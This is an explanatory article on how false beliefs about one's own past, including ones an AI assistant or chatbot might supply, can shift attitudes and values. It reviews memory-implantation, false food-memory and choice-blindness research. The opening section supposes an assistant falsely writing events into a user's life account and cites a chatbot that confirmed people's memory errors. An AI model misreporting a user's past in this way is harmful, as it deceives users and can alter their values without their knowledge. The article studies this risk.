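# Manipulation of people's beliefs about their own past by artificial agents

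## How beliefs about one's past are formed and why values depend on them

Manipulation of a person's beliefs about their own past is influence that leads them to accept a false account of what they have done, felt or said, through some fault in how they come to believe it. Among artificial agents, a chatbot can assert such an account, an image generator can illustrate it, and an assistant that keeps notes on earlier conversations can misreport what its user wrote. "Agent" here means any system that selects or produces what it tells a user. The term doesn't imply intent, since a program that garbles a date can leave a person with the same false belief as one built to mislead.

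Persuasion is influence through reasons or appeals that a person can weigh for themselves. Deception is deliberately creating a false belief. Manipulation is influence that works through a fault in how a person comes to believe, feel or want something, instead of through good reasons. Philosophers disagree about what that fault is.

False beliefs about one's past can also affect one's judgments about what one wants, because people consult their past when making those judgments. Someone who believes she once gave up a job on principle has what she takes to be a reason to think the principle is important to her. If she never gave up the job, she doesn't have that reason, but she may still be convinced that the principle is important to her.

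### Remembering as reconstruction

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett argued in 1932 that people construct their memories and seldom reproduce an event as it was. Later work supports Bartlett. In *Defending the narrative self* (2026), the philosopher Marya Schechtman cites studies in which patients who had trouble remembering specific events also had trouble imagining future ones. She also cites brain scans that show heavy overlap between remembering and imagining.

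Suppose that a woman called Ana went to a family picnic by a river when she was twelve. Her brain encoded the picnic as it happened. In an essay for the magazine Longreads, the neuroscientist Tim Requarth (2026) describes how the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, binds together what a person saw, heard and felt. Even during encoding, people leave out parts of a scene and add others. Ana never noticed the colour of the rug. She smelled smoke, assumed that her uncle had lit the barbecue, and kept the assumption along with the smell.

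Storage happens over hours and days, as the hippocampus replays the pattern and strengthens it in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Neuroscientists call this consolidation. When Ana recalls the picnic at thirty-five, some of the same sensory patterns become faintly active again, and she fills the gaps with what she knows about picnics in general. Her present mood and her memories of other outings can also get mixed in. She may then consolidate the altered version, and she has no untouched original to check it against.

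Source monitoring is the process by which people judge whether a mental content came from experience, imagination, a picture or another person's report. For example, Ana may remember a dog leaping into the water and have to decide whether she saw it or her brother told her about it. Memories are not labelled with their source, so people infer it from features such as sound, colour, a sense of place, or traces of the effort of imagining. *Monitoring what is real*, a study of how people make these judgements, gives the example of someone who remembers hearing a news story but cannot picture it, and so concludes that it came from the radio rather than television. These inferences are usually right because memories of real events tend to have more sensory and spatial detail than memories of imagined ones, but the two overlap. If Ana's brother told the story well, she may picture the dog as sharply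 as anything she saw.

The misinformation effect occurs when false information received after an event distorts a person's memory of it. Psychologists usually study it in three stages: people witness something, receive false information about it, and then take a memory test. *Susceptibility to long-term misinformation effect outside of the laboratory* (Lommen, Engelhard and van den Hout, 2013) summarises a classic experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and two colleagues. Participants saw pictures of a road accident that included a red car at either a stop sign or a yield sign. The experimenters then asked everyone a question that mentioned a yield sign. When participants later had to pick out the picture they had seen, 71% of those who had seen the yield sign chose correctly, compared with 41% of those who had seen the stop sign and been misled by the question.

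Lommen and colleagues ran a more realistic test with Dutch soldiers who had returned from Afghanistan. Two months after the deployment, an interviewer described a harmless missile attack on the soldiers' base on New Year's Eve, including the sound of the explosion and the sight of the gravel, and asked whether they had experienced it. The attack never happened, and 213 soldiers said they had not experienced it. Seven months later, 55 of those 213 (26%) ticked it on a questionnaire about their own deployment. Some of the 26% may reflect ordinary changes in soldiers' answers over time, because the study had no comparison group that had never heard of the attack, and reports of other stressful events also rose by 10% on average over the same months. The questionnaire also did not show whether soldiers who ticked the attack could picture the explosion or merely supposed that the attack must have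 happened.

Reconstruction can still serve memory well. Schechtman, drawing on the psychologists Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis, argues that a memory distilled from several similar occasions is often more useful than an exact copy of one. *Why might animals remember?*, a paper on the functions of memory, points out that reliably producing errors under chosen experimental conditions is little evidence of how often people err in ordinary life. There is also no single trait of suggestibility behind all such errors. According to *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?*, a systematic review, accepting a false detail of a witnessed event correlates only very weakly with remembering a whole event that never occurred. Results about eyewitness details are therefore a poor guide to how easily someone would accept a false episode from their own life.

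### Believing and recollecting

An autobiographical belief is the belief that something happened to oneself, with or without any sense of remembering it. Recollection is the experience of mentally reliving a past event. The two usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust* (Zhang, Otgaar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that many people are sure their family celebrated their first birthday but don't recollect it. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget vividly recalled a stranger trying to kidnap him in infancy, and he continued to "remember" it after learning years later that his nanny had made the story up. Strictly speaking, a false memory is a recollection of an event or detail that did not occur, so a person can hold a false autobiographical belief without having a false memory.

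Clark, Nash and colleagues (2012), in *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, separated belief in an event from memory of it in the laboratory. They filmed 20 people copying simple actions such as clapping, and two days later showed them footage doctored to suggest they had performed two more. On a scale with a maximum of 8, participants rated their belief in the fake actions at 5.93 on average and their memory of them at 5.78. The researchers then revealed which clips they had faked. Belief dropped to 2.63, about the same as for actions that nobody had performed or suggested. Memory dropped only to 3.73, clearly above the 2.55 for those other actions. The sample was small and the actions trivial, but the gap is hard to explain if belief and recollection are the same thing.

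Belief seems easier to change than recollection. Zhang and colleagues report from earlier research that the credibility of what other people say affects whether someone forms a false autobiographical belief, but not how vivid the resulting recollection is. People who come to believe that an event happened may later build a recollection of it from general knowledge and pieces of other episodes. A trusted record of the past can therefore change what someone believes about their life before they can picture the event, and perhaps even if they never picture it.

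### Three routes from a false past to a changed value

Researchers who study what people want measure attitudes, preferences and values, which are different things. An attitude is a rating of an issue or thing. Ana might rate closing a polluting factory eight out of ten. A preference is a ranking of options, as when she would choose a clean river over the factory's jobs if the town could not have both. A value is a lasting standard she uses to make both judgments, such as the conviction that people should protect the natural world. Evidence about one is not evidence about the others, since a person can stop liking egg salad or change their mind about a tax without changing their standards.

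Now suppose that Ana asks an assistant with access to her old messages and photographs to write an account of her teenage years. The assistant falsely writes that she swam in the river at the picnic and was ill for a week because of waste from a factory upstream, and that at seventeen she marched to have the factory closed. Ana recollects neither event but believes both happened, because the rest of the account is right.

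The march could affect Ana by leading her to infer that she must care about rivers, since she marched for one. The American psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s that people often learn their own attitudes as an observer would, by looking at what they do. *Does choice change preferences?* illustrates this with a shopper who is unsure whether she likes a shampoo, remembers buying it before, and concludes that she must like it. Bem held that people rely on their conduct only to the extent that their inner sense of what they think is weak or unclear, and only if they acted freely. If Ana's school had made her march, she should infer much less from it.

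The most direct test of this route comes from Albarracín and Wyer (2000), in *The Cognitive Impact of Past Behavior*. They recruited 36 students who were neutral about whether their university should require comprehensive exams before graduation. The students were told that a computer could detect their unconscious reactions to policies flashed on a screen too briefly to read, and they pressed "yes" or "no" after each flash. The computer then reported how they had "voted", but its report on the exams was false. A random half were told that they had voted in favour, and the other half that they had voted against. On a scale from 0 to 9, the first half rated voting for the exams at 5.7 on average, and the others at 3.7. When the experimenters asked for a real vote, 72% of the first half supported the exams, compared with 11% of the others. None of the students could recollect supporting or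 opposing anything, so believing that they had done so was enough to affect their attitudes and votes.

Because students might have wanted to look consistent, Albarracín and Wyer ran a second experiment, with 96 students, using a ballot box that appeared to be anonymous. The gap remained, at 45% against 9%. This time two thirds of the students had started with strong views for or against the exams. Among them the gap in votes was 41% to 13%, smaller than the 52% to 0% among the neutral students, which is the direction Bem's account would predict. The difference between the gaps was not statistically significant, but with so few students a real difference could easily have gone undetected. The result also counts against a rival explanation, cognitive dissonance, in which people change their attitudes to relieve the discomfort of having acted against them. Dissonance should have made the effect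 depend on students' earlier views, and Albarracín and Wyer found no reliable sign that it did. They did find hints that distraction weakened the effect, so some students may have been searching their memories for reasons to justify the supposed vote.

*Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory* (Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues, 2017) examined the same mechanism using real choices. People rate items such as holiday destinations, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Ratings tend to rise for chosen items and fall for rejected ones. Part of this change is a statistical artefact, because ratings are noisy and a choice can reveal a preference that the first rating missed. To remove the artefact, the researchers compared these ratings with a condition in which people gave both ratings before choosing. A real change remained only for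 pairs where participants correctly remembered which item they had chosen and which they had rejected, and the same held for 12 patients with memory impairment. The researchers did not control what participants remembered, so greater attention to some choices could explain both the better memory and the change in ratings. But the finding is consistent with the false-vote results. Past conduct seems to change a preference when the person has it in mind as something they did.

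Ana's supposed illness works differently, because she need not infer anything about her character from it. She believes she has learned that the river makes her ill, so the thought of swimming there puts her off. This is learned aversion, and its counterpart is learned liking. People ordinarily acquire an aversion by actually being sick. Ana never was, so any aversion she has must come from believing in the illness or imagining it. *The consequences of suggesting false childhood food events* (Bernstein, Scoboria and Arnold, 2015) pooled eight experiments in which psychologists suggested false childhood experiences with food to 1,369 people. Change in autobiographical belief accounted for the whole effect of the suggestion on people's present liking for the food. Those experiments measured preferences for particular foods. To end up with a value, Ana would have to go further, from "that river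 made me ill" to "nobody should foul a river", and the food data do not show that people take this step.

Both false events could also change how Ana understands her life as a whole. The American psychologist Dan McAdams developed the idea of narrative identity, the life story through which a person understands who they are. If Ana believes that the illness and the march happened, she can tell a story in which the river hurt her, she fought back, and she has been that kind of person ever since. A value central to that story is harder to give up than an opinion about one factory, because giving it up would mean revising her idea of herself.

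Schechtman draws on the developmental psychologist Robyn Fivush to explain where such stories come from. Small children can recall single events, and they learn to join them into a personal history by going over the day with adults, who ask what happened next, who was sad and why, and what the child would like another time. The adult supplies many of the links and some of the judgements, so a person's story is partly made by other people from the start. *Tracing memory suppression and transformation*, a review of research on forgetting, describes accounts of memory in which a person's life story restricts what they encode and can later retrieve. If these accounts are right, a false event that fits the story could seem more believable because of the true ones that come to mind alongside it.

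Galen Strawson argues that telling one's life as a story always involves revision and invention, and leads people away from an accurate understanding of themselves. Schechtman concedes that life stories select, interpret and reconstruct, but denies that this makes them misleading, because facts can still constrain them. Even a defender of life stories can object to the march in Ana's case. She never went to any protests, so the march can't be a useful condensation of several real ones. The weakness of this route is empirical. McAdams told Requarth that people could come to encode AI-generated videos of themselves as things that had happened to them, and then perhaps as important parts of their life story, but this is an informed prediction that still needs to be tested.

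### The two links

For an artificial agent to change someone's values in any of these ways, it must change what the person believes about their past, and the new belief must alter what they value. Researchers have mostly tested these links one at a time. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), a chatbot questioned people about a filmed robbery and confirmed their mistakes. These people formed about three times as many false memories as people who were not questioned, but the memories concerned a stranger's crime, and the experiment did not examine anyone's values. In the food studies, psychologists rather than a machine planted the belief. Albarracín and Wyer's experiment comes closest to testing both links together, because a computer misreported people's own behavior and their attitudes shifted to match.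 However, the computer's message was scripted and concerned a vote on campus policy from only a few minutes earlier.

Combining separate results requires assuming that a belief acquired from an AI system affects values in the same way as one acquired from a psychologist. It also requires multiplying the effect of accepting a false event by the share of people who accept it. If 30 out of 100 people accept the event and their ratings shift by two points as a result, the average shift across all 100 is 0.6 points, assuming the event has no effect on those who reject it. An experiment could miss such a small average shift even if the change in those 30 people was large.

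## Childhood events planted by suggestion, and the foods people then avoided

In the early 1990s, some psychologists feared that therapists were unwittingly leading patients to "recover" memories of childhood abuse that had never happened. Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell's 1995 experiment, known as "lost in the mall", tested whether suggestion could make adults remember an entire event that had not taken place. It led to many similar studies and a debate that continues today. About ten years later, Loftus and others began studying how a planted event affects people's present tastes, using food as the test case.

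### Lost in the mall

Drouin, Ross and Cornelius (2025) describe the procedure in *Current state of 'lost in the mall'*. A parent or adult sibling of each of the 24 participants gave the researchers three true stories from the participant's early childhood and details of where the family used to shop. The researchers used those details to write a false fourth story, in which the participant, aged about five, was lost in a mall for a long time until an elderly woman found the child crying and the family was reunited. The relative confirmed that no such event had happened at that age. Participants read all four stories in a booklet, believing their relative had supplied them all, and wrote down what they remembered. Over the next few weeks, the researchers interviewed them twice and pressed for more detail.

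Six of the 24 participants (25%) reported remembering all or part of the false event. Loftus and Pickrell presented this as proof that such memories can exist, not as an estimate of how common they are.

The procedure puts a lot of pressure on memory because the false story comes from a trusted relative, it sits among true ones, and the participant has three chances to picture it. In one account, summarised by Drouin and colleagues, a person first accepts that the event is plausible, then constructs an image or story of it, and finally mistakes that construction for something they experienced. The last step is an error of source monitoring, and repeated interviews give people more opportunity to make it. When another team told 51 students that they had once spilled a punch bowl on a bride's parents at a wedding, or caused a similar mishap, nobody remembered the event at the first interview,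 but a quarter did by the third.

Rates of false memory vary widely between studies, partly because researchers count different things. In 2015 Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter reported that 70% of the students they had falsely accused of a teenage crime developed rich false memories of it. Critics recoded the same reports to separate students who seemed to remember the crime from those who accepted that it had happened but didn't remember it, and put the rate at 26–30%. In 2017 Alan Scoboria and colleagues applied a single coding scheme to 423 reports from eight studies. They classified about 30% as false memories, a third of them only partial, and found that another 23% of participants had accepted the suggestion to some degree without remembering the event.

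### How many people remembered anything

In *Lost in the Mall Again*, Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023) repeated the original experiment in Ireland with 123 participants and an analysis plan they published in advance. Their coders found false memories in 15% of participants after the booklet, 19% after the first interview and 35% after the second. Most of these were partial, and the coders judged only 8% of participants to have a full false memory.

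The participants described themselves differently. Just before the researchers revealed the deception, 14% said they remembered getting lost, and another 52% said they did not remember it but believed it had happened. The researchers then told everyone that one of the four stories was false, and 85% correctly picked the shopping trip. This suggests that few of them were as sure of the false event as of the real ones. It doesn't show that most had realised earlier that the story was false, because they had to choose one, and many of the true stories were old family favourites that they could easily rule out.

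Chris Brewin and Bernice Andrews, the most persistent critics of this research, reviewed the field in *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* (2016). They argued that a full memory requires both an experience of recollection and confidence that it is accurate. On average, implantation studies produced some experience of recollection in 47% of participants, but probably full memories in only 15%.

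In *Lost in the Mall?*, Andrews and Brewin (2024) reanalysed the transcripts that Murphy and colleagues had made public. They divided the false story into six core details, such as crying and the elderly woman, and counted how many each person explicitly recalled. People originally coded as having a false memory recalled fewer than two on average. Twenty percent of those coded as having full memories, and 58% of those coded as having partial ones, did not recall being lost at all. About half also described something that might really have happened to them, such as getting lost in a different shop. As Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025) explain in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*, Andrews and Brewin then excluded people with possibly true experiences, required a minimum number of core details, and considered whether participants said they remembered the event. This reduced the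 false-memory rate from 35% to 4%.

In *Still Lost in the Mall*, a reply published in 2025, Kimberley Wade and colleagues objected that these criteria exclude genuine false memories. People reconstruct the past from fragments, so a false memory of one shopping trip should contain pieces of real trips, general knowledge and guesswork. They added that even a low rate can matter in practice. They are right about how memory works, but their argument makes the theory hard to test on such an ordinary event. Somebody who got lost in a supermarket at six and now remembers it happening in a shopping centre at five has made a much smaller mistake than somebody who invents the episode. Neither count is very reliable, either. Szojka and colleagues note that agreement between coders fell as low as 0.60 for the replication and 0.49 for the reanalysis, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what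 chance would produce.

Much of this dispute concerns courtrooms, where it matters whether a witness remembers an event or only believes it happened. But belief alone may be enough to change a person's tastes and values, and 66% of the Irish participants said they either remembered or believed the false event. That figure probably overstates the effect of the suggestion, because the study had no comparison group that never received the story, and getting lost in a shop is common. The researchers excluded 63 other volunteers, about a third of everyone who began the study, because their relatives thought it might really have happened to them. The food experiments did have comparison groups, and most also measured belief before and after the suggestion.

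### A false profile from a computer

A student's honours thesis in 2001 gave the first hint that planted events might affect people's preferences. She falsely told some participants that their earlier answers showed that a small dog had attacked them in childhood. They became more confident that this had happened, and those who believed it were less keen than a comparison group to own a small dog, though the sample was small. *False Memories About Food Can Lead to Food Avoidance* (Bernstein, Laney and colleagues, 2005) developed the idea into a procedure that most later studies followed.

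In the first of two sessions, participants fill in questionnaires for what they think is a study of food and personality. One lists about 24 childhood experiences with food, and participants rate each from 1 (definitely did not happen before the age of ten) to 8 (definitely did). The researchers hide the experience they are interested in, such as "got sick after eating egg salad", among the others. Other questionnaires ask participants how much they like about 60 foods, or what they would choose to eat at an imaginary party.

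A week later the participants return and receive a profile of their early experiences with food. The researchers wrote it, but they say a computer generated it from the participants' answers. To make the profile believable, they place the false statement among several that are true of most children, such as that they disliked spinach or were happy when a classmate brought in sweets. Participants then spend a few minutes thinking about the false event, perhaps imagining where they were and who was with them, or considering how it affected their adult personality. They fill in the questionnaires again, then say whether they remember the event, believe it happened without remembering it, or are positive it did not happen. Researchers usually call someone a believer if their confidence that the event happened rose and they chose one of the first two answers.

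In Bernstein and colleagues' first experiment, a false report of illness from dill pickles made people more confident that it had happened, but the drop in their appetite for pickles was small enough to be due to chance. A similar report about hard-boiled eggs had no clear effect on confidence or appetite. The second experiment measured belief both before and after the suggestion, which let them identify the people who had accepted it. Those people said they would avoid the food.

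In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, Geraerts, Bernstein and colleagues (2008) observed what people ate. They recruited 180 students at Maastricht University and falsely told 120 of them that egg salad had made them ill as children. They also questioned parents and dropped five students who had probably been ill. Of the students given the false statement, 41 came to believe it, and their confidence rose by 3.3 points on an eight-point scale. Only three of the 41 said they remembered the illness. Another 58 were no more confident than at the start.

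After the second session, the researchers offered everyone sandwiches with five different fillings, supposedly as a thank-you, and an experimenter who did not know which profile each person had received recorded their choices. Both believers and non-believers ate fewer egg salad sandwiches than the comparison group, and the difference was at least as large for non-believers, so belief can't explain the immediate effect. Geraerts and colleagues think the suggestion had reminded believers and non-believers alike what it is like to be sick from egg salad.

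Four months later a different experimenter invited the students to a taste test at another laboratory, and 153 came. This time the believers ate fewer egg salad sandwiches than either of the other groups, while all three ate similar amounts of the other fillings. The reminder seems to have worn off for the non-believers, while the believers still had a reason to avoid egg salad. In the earlier session the believers had eaten no less of it than the non-believers, which is evidence against the possibility that they had always liked it less and found the story easier to accept for that reason.

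### Who accepts the story

The same worry is harder to dismiss in the experiments with happy memories. In *Asparagus, a Love Story*, Laney, Morris and colleagues (2008) told students that they had loved asparagus as children. In the first of two experiments, 22 of the 46 students who had initially doubted this came to believe it. These believers rated their liking for asparagus at 6.1 out of 8, compared with 3.8 in the comparison group, and said they would pay more for it. Over a quarter of the comparison group said they would never buy asparagus, but none of the believers said this.

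Believers and the comparison group had given similar ratings before the suggestion, which is evidence of a real change. But when Laney and colleagues compared everyone who had received the suggestion with everyone who had not, they found no significant difference in liking in either experiment. They took this as evidence against the idea that just hearing "loved" next to "asparagus" makes people like it more, since that should have affected the whole group. The same result would also be expected if the suggestion had mainly sorted people, with those who already liked asparagus accepting it and those who disliked asparagus rejecting it. In the second experiment, non-believers found a photograph of asparagus less appetising than the comparison group did (2.6 against 4.0), which fits this explanation. Some students in the comparison group, who had received no suggestion, also believed that they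 had loved asparagus from the start, often for reasons like "I like asparagus now, so this could have happened". Evidently people also use their current preferences to infer what happened in their past.

*The consequences of suggesting false childhood food events* pools eight experiments, including the egg salad and asparagus studies, because a larger sample can reveal a small average change. Of the participants, 832 had received a false suggestion and 537 had not. The table gives their average ratings afterwards, on scales from 1 to 8. For suggestions of illness, the researchers reversed the liking scores, so a higher figure always means a preference closer to the one suggested.

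| Group | People | Confidence that the event happened | Liking in the suggested direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 537 | 2.02 | 4.31 |
| Rejected the suggestion | 437 | 1.94 | 4.18 |
| Believed without remembering | 336 | 4.01 | 4.99 |
| Reported remembering | 59 | 6.22 | 5.59 |

The researchers used a mediation analysis, which divides an effect into the part that passes through some intermediate step and the part that does not. The intermediate step here was the change in belief. Each link has a coefficient, which shows by how many standard deviations one thing changes when another rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ. From suggestion to belief the coefficient was 0.24, and from belief to liking it was 0.26. Multiplying them gives the effect that passes through belief:

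0.24 × 0.26 ≈ 0.06

The total effect of the suggestion on liking was also 0.06. Once the researchers accounted for belief, the remaining direct effect was −0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero.

An effect of 0.06 sounds negligible, and on the rating scale it comes to only 0.3 of a point. But that is an average over everyone who heard the suggestion, and more than half rejected it. The 395 people who accepted it (47.5%) had an average liking of 5.08, or 0.77 above the comparison group. The other 52.5% were 0.13 below it. Weighting each difference by its share of the group gives the average:

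(0.475 × 0.77) − (0.525 × 0.13) ≈ 0.37 − 0.07 = 0.30

It is uncertain how much of the believers' 0.77 the suggestion caused, because researchers could randomly assign who heard it but not who believed it. The mediation analysis also did not adjust for how much people had liked the food beforehand, because two of the eight studies had not measured this. Only the 0.30 comes from comparing randomly assigned groups, and its p-value of 0.033 is not far below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. If the suggestion had no effect on people who rejected it, its average effect on those who accepted it would be 0.30 ÷ 0.475, or about 0.6 of a point. The egg salad experiment gives some reason to doubt this assumption, at least in the first hour, so the true figure could be lower.

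### Belief without recollection

People who believed the event had happened but didn't remember it shifted their preferences about as much as people who said they remembered it. The average shift was somewhat larger in the second group, but that group had only 59 people, and the difference was within the margin of error. The data support the conclusion that belief is enough to shift preferences, but they don't rule out that remembering adds to the effect.

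The belief did not have to be strong, either. Those who believed without remembering had an average confidence of 4.01, still slightly on the "did not happen" side of the scale. Brewin and Andrews criticize experiments with false profiles because participants usually still think the event is unlikely. That is a good reason not to call the result a false memory. But a modest rise in suspicion about one's past still went together with a change in taste, and such a rise is presumably much easier to produce than a vivid recollection.

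Positive suggestions worked better than negative ones. Among people told that they had loved a food, 48% came to believe it and another 13% reported remembering it, compared with 37% and 5% of people told that a food had made them ill. The same increase in belief also went with a larger change in liking when the suggestion was positive. The comparison is not entirely fair, because "you loved asparagus the first time you tried it" is less specific than a claim that a food made you sick, and people accept vague suggestions more readily. All the positive suggestions were about asparagus, so nobody knows whether the advantage extends to other foods.

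### Whether participants were playing along

Bernstein and Loftus (2009), in *The Consequences of False Memories for Food Preferences and Choices*, offer several reasons to doubt that participants guessed the purpose of these experiments and reported a belief and a change of taste just to be helpful. Up to 40% of people believed a false report that strawberry ice cream had once made them ill, and then said they wanted less of it, but the same report about chocolate chip cookies had no effect. Participants trying to be helpful should have gone along with both, though they may have found the cookie story too implausible to pretend to believe. Potato chips provide better evidence, because people came to believe that chips had once made them ill but showed no sign of avoiding them. Someone trying to please the researchers would have had good reason to report the belief and avoid the chips.

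In another study the researchers planted false clues that they were investigating childhood obesity. Most participants believed the clues, and Laney and colleagues report that those who realised the study was about false memory were no more likely to show signs of a false memory. Laney and colleagues also gave the asparagus participants a questionnaire that measures the desire to make a good impression. High scorers were no more susceptible than low scorers, although this desire differs somewhat from wanting an experiment to succeed.

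The eating studies provide the best evidence that politeness towards the experimenter is a poor explanation for these effects, because people thought the experiment was over when they ate. At the end of the egg salad experiment, only five students thought it had anything to do with memory, four of them in the comparison group, and none had connected the taste test with the earlier sessions. Researchers at another laboratory told people that they had probably been ill after eating spoiled peach yogurt. A week later, in what they took to be unrelated market research, these people ate less peach yogurt than people who had not heard the suggestion. Politeness could still explain some of the questionnaire results, especially those collected minutes after the false profile.

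### From foods to values

The failure with potato chips and cookies may matter more for values than the success with egg salad. Bernstein and Loftus point out that people tend to develop real aversions to unfamiliar foods. Someone who has eaten hundreds of cookies has plenty of evidence that she likes them, and one supposed illness at the age of six does little to change that. People probably have similar evidence for many of their values. A man who has cared for his parents for ten years knows from experience that family is important to him, and a false story about one afternoon in his childhood should make little difference. Values that he has seldom had to act on could be more vulnerable to such a story, but the food experiments did not test this.

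These experiments also tested only learned liking and aversion, not what people infer about their own character from a false past. Nobody asked the people who believed the asparagus suggestion whether they had come to care more about their health, although part of the research's appeal was the hope that such beliefs might help people eat better. *The consequences of suggesting false childhood food events* describes an experiment that came a little closer to testing how people see themselves. Researchers suggested to some high school students that they had had a good experience of public speaking as children, and the students spoke better in front of an audience after recounting a specific memory of it. The improvement may have come from confidence, and it does not show that the students came to value public speaking.

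In separate work, psychologists have secretly altered people's survey answers to study whether a false belief about their past can also change their moral or political views.

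## Falsified survey answers that shifted political attitudes

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that a choice or answer presented as one's own differs from the one originally given. Johansson, Hall and colleagues first demonstrated it with photographs in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and sometimes asked participants why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

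Participants objected immediately to only 46 of 354 swaps (13%). The figure was at most 26% even when it included people who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Participants caught swaps between very different faces no more often than swaps between similar ones.

Participants also explained choices they hadn't made, and raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as their explanations of real choices. Some people who had picked a blonde woman said they had chosen her for her dark hair, which only the other woman had. This is confabulation, which means sincerely giving reasons for a choice one did not make or details of something that did not happen. Other participants described the face they had originally picked. For example, some praised the woman's smile, although the woman in the photograph they were now holding looked solemn. These participants had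 evidently kept some memory of their real choice.

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used a paper survey to test whether the effect extends to moral opinions. Critics had doubted that it would, because few people care much which of two strangers is more attractive. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a strip of paper had come away, reversing the meaning of some statements. Someone who had strongly agreed that buying sex was "morally reprehensible" might find that they had strongly agreed it was "morally defensible". Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original view. The researchers revealed the trick soon afterwards, so the experiment couldn't show whether it had any lasting effect on participants' opinions.

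### A tablet that moved people's answers

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues waited a week before revealing that answers had been falsified. Their first experiment included 140 people from the campus of Lund University in Sweden. Each participant used a tablet to rate 12 political proposals, such as whether the state should take over responsibility for schools from local councils. They marked their answer on a line from "completely disagree" to "completely agree", and their certainty on a second line.

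The experimenter then said that the tablet would display four of the answers at random, but the program had moved two of the four across the midpoint. It moved marks showing agreement to a random point between 15 and 35 on a 100-point scale, and marks showing disagreement to a random point between 65 and 85. Participants read each proposal aloud and said where their mark was and what it meant. A randomly chosen half also explained why they held that view, and the experimenter avoided discussing it with them. All participants could press a "change" button and redraw a mark, and the researchers counted an altered answer as accepted if the participant did not change it.

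A few minutes later, the participants filled in a paper survey that included the same four proposals, and about a week later they filled in another. The researchers measured how far each answer had moved from the original towards or past the midpoint of a 100 mm line. For example, someone who first marked 75, then 40, and then 70 a week later had shifted by 35 mm at first and 5 mm after a week.

Participants accepted 51.6% of the altered answers. A week later, 41% of the accepted answers were still on the opposite side of the midpoint from the person's original mark, compared with 12% of the unaltered answers. Strandberg and colleagues repeated the experiment with 232 people and found similar results.

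| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 140 | 232 |
| Altered answers accepted | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| Across the midpoint after a week: accepted alterations | 41% | 47% |
| Across the midpoint after a week: corrected alterations | 10% | 8% |
| Across the midpoint after a week: unaltered answers | 12% | 17% |
| Extra shift in altered answers, minutes later | 12.8 mm | 12.1 mm |
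| Extra shift in altered answers, after a week | 4.6 mm | 7.3 mm |

### How much of the shift the tablet caused

The gap between 41% and 12% overstates the effect of the false answers, because participants chose which alterations to accept. In the first experiment, they had originally rated their certainty at 56 out of 100 for the answers whose alterations they accepted and 70 for those they corrected. People also tend to place views they are unsure of closer to the midpoint of the scale, so a small change is enough to move those views across it. Some might have crossed it within a week even without the false answers. Comparing accepted alterations with corrected ones doesn't solve the problem, since it mostly compares weaker views with firmer ones.

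The program chose at random which answers to alter, so a fair test compares all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones. In the first experiment, the altered answers shifted by 12.8 mm more within minutes, and 8.2 mm of this difference disappeared over the following week:

12.8 − 8.2 = 4.6 mm

In the second experiment, the difference after a week was 7.3 mm (12.1 − 4.8). Across both experiments, the lasting effect was about 6 mm on a 100 mm line.

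The same approach gives a fairer estimate of how many answers ended up on the other side. Combining the accepted and corrected alterations from the first experiment gives:

(0.516 × 41%) + (0.484 × 10%) ≈ 26%

This is 14 percentage points above the 12% for unaltered answers. In the second experiment, the figures were about 27% for altered answers and 17% for unaltered ones, a difference of 10 points. So a week later, roughly one in ten to one in seven of the altered answers were on the other side because of the tablet's false report.

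These averages include alterations that people rejected. If those had no effect, the average effect on accepted answers after a week was 4.6 ÷ 0.516, or about 9 mm, in the first experiment and 7.3 ÷ 0.496, or about 15 mm, in the second. The true figures may be slightly lower, because some rejected alterations probably had an effect. In the second experiment, people who spent longer on an altered answer before correcting it still moved somewhat towards it. Strandberg and colleagues think some of them had begun to argue for the false answer before they changed it back.

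A shift of 9 to 15 mm is still considerable for views on current political issues, given that participants saw the false answer once and nobody reminded them of it during the week. The shift also lasted much longer than the few minutes over which Albarracín and Wyer measured the effect of false votes on a campus policy.

### Why giving reasons enlarged the change

Participants who accepted an altered answer shifted further if they also explained it. Strandberg and colleagues combined the two experiments and estimated that accepted answers that participants only confirmed shifted 16.6 mm more within minutes than corrected ones. Giving reasons added another 9.8 mm (plausible range 3.4 to 16.1 mm). After a week, accepted answers had shifted by roughly 20 mm among people who gave reasons and 10 mm among those who did not.

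Participants could give elaborate reasons for the falsified answers. *The malleability of political attitudes* (Strandberg, 2020) describes a participant in a later experiment who had marked 93 out of 100 in favour of bringing back a tax on the rich. The tablet showed her answer as 15. She explained that "just because you earn more money you shouldn't get punished for that", and added that high earners had often studied for years and might be willing to share their money in other ways.

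Strandberg and colleagues explain the shift mainly through Bem's idea that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. The woman had apparently marked 15, and then she heard herself defend that answer, which was further evidence that she opposed the tax. On this view she was reasoning sensibly from false evidence. She also had some memory of her original opinion, so she might be expected to settle somewhere between that opinion and the false answer.

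The size of the immediate shift roughly fits this account. In the first experiment, people's original marks averaged 23 mm from the midpoint, and the program moved them to about 25 mm on the other side, a change of about 48 mm. If people gave equal weight to their original view and the false one, their answers should have shifted by half that distance, or 24 mm. Accepted answers did shift by about 24 mm in the survey a few minutes later. However, the result would be the same if half of the people fully adopted the false answer and the other half ignored it.

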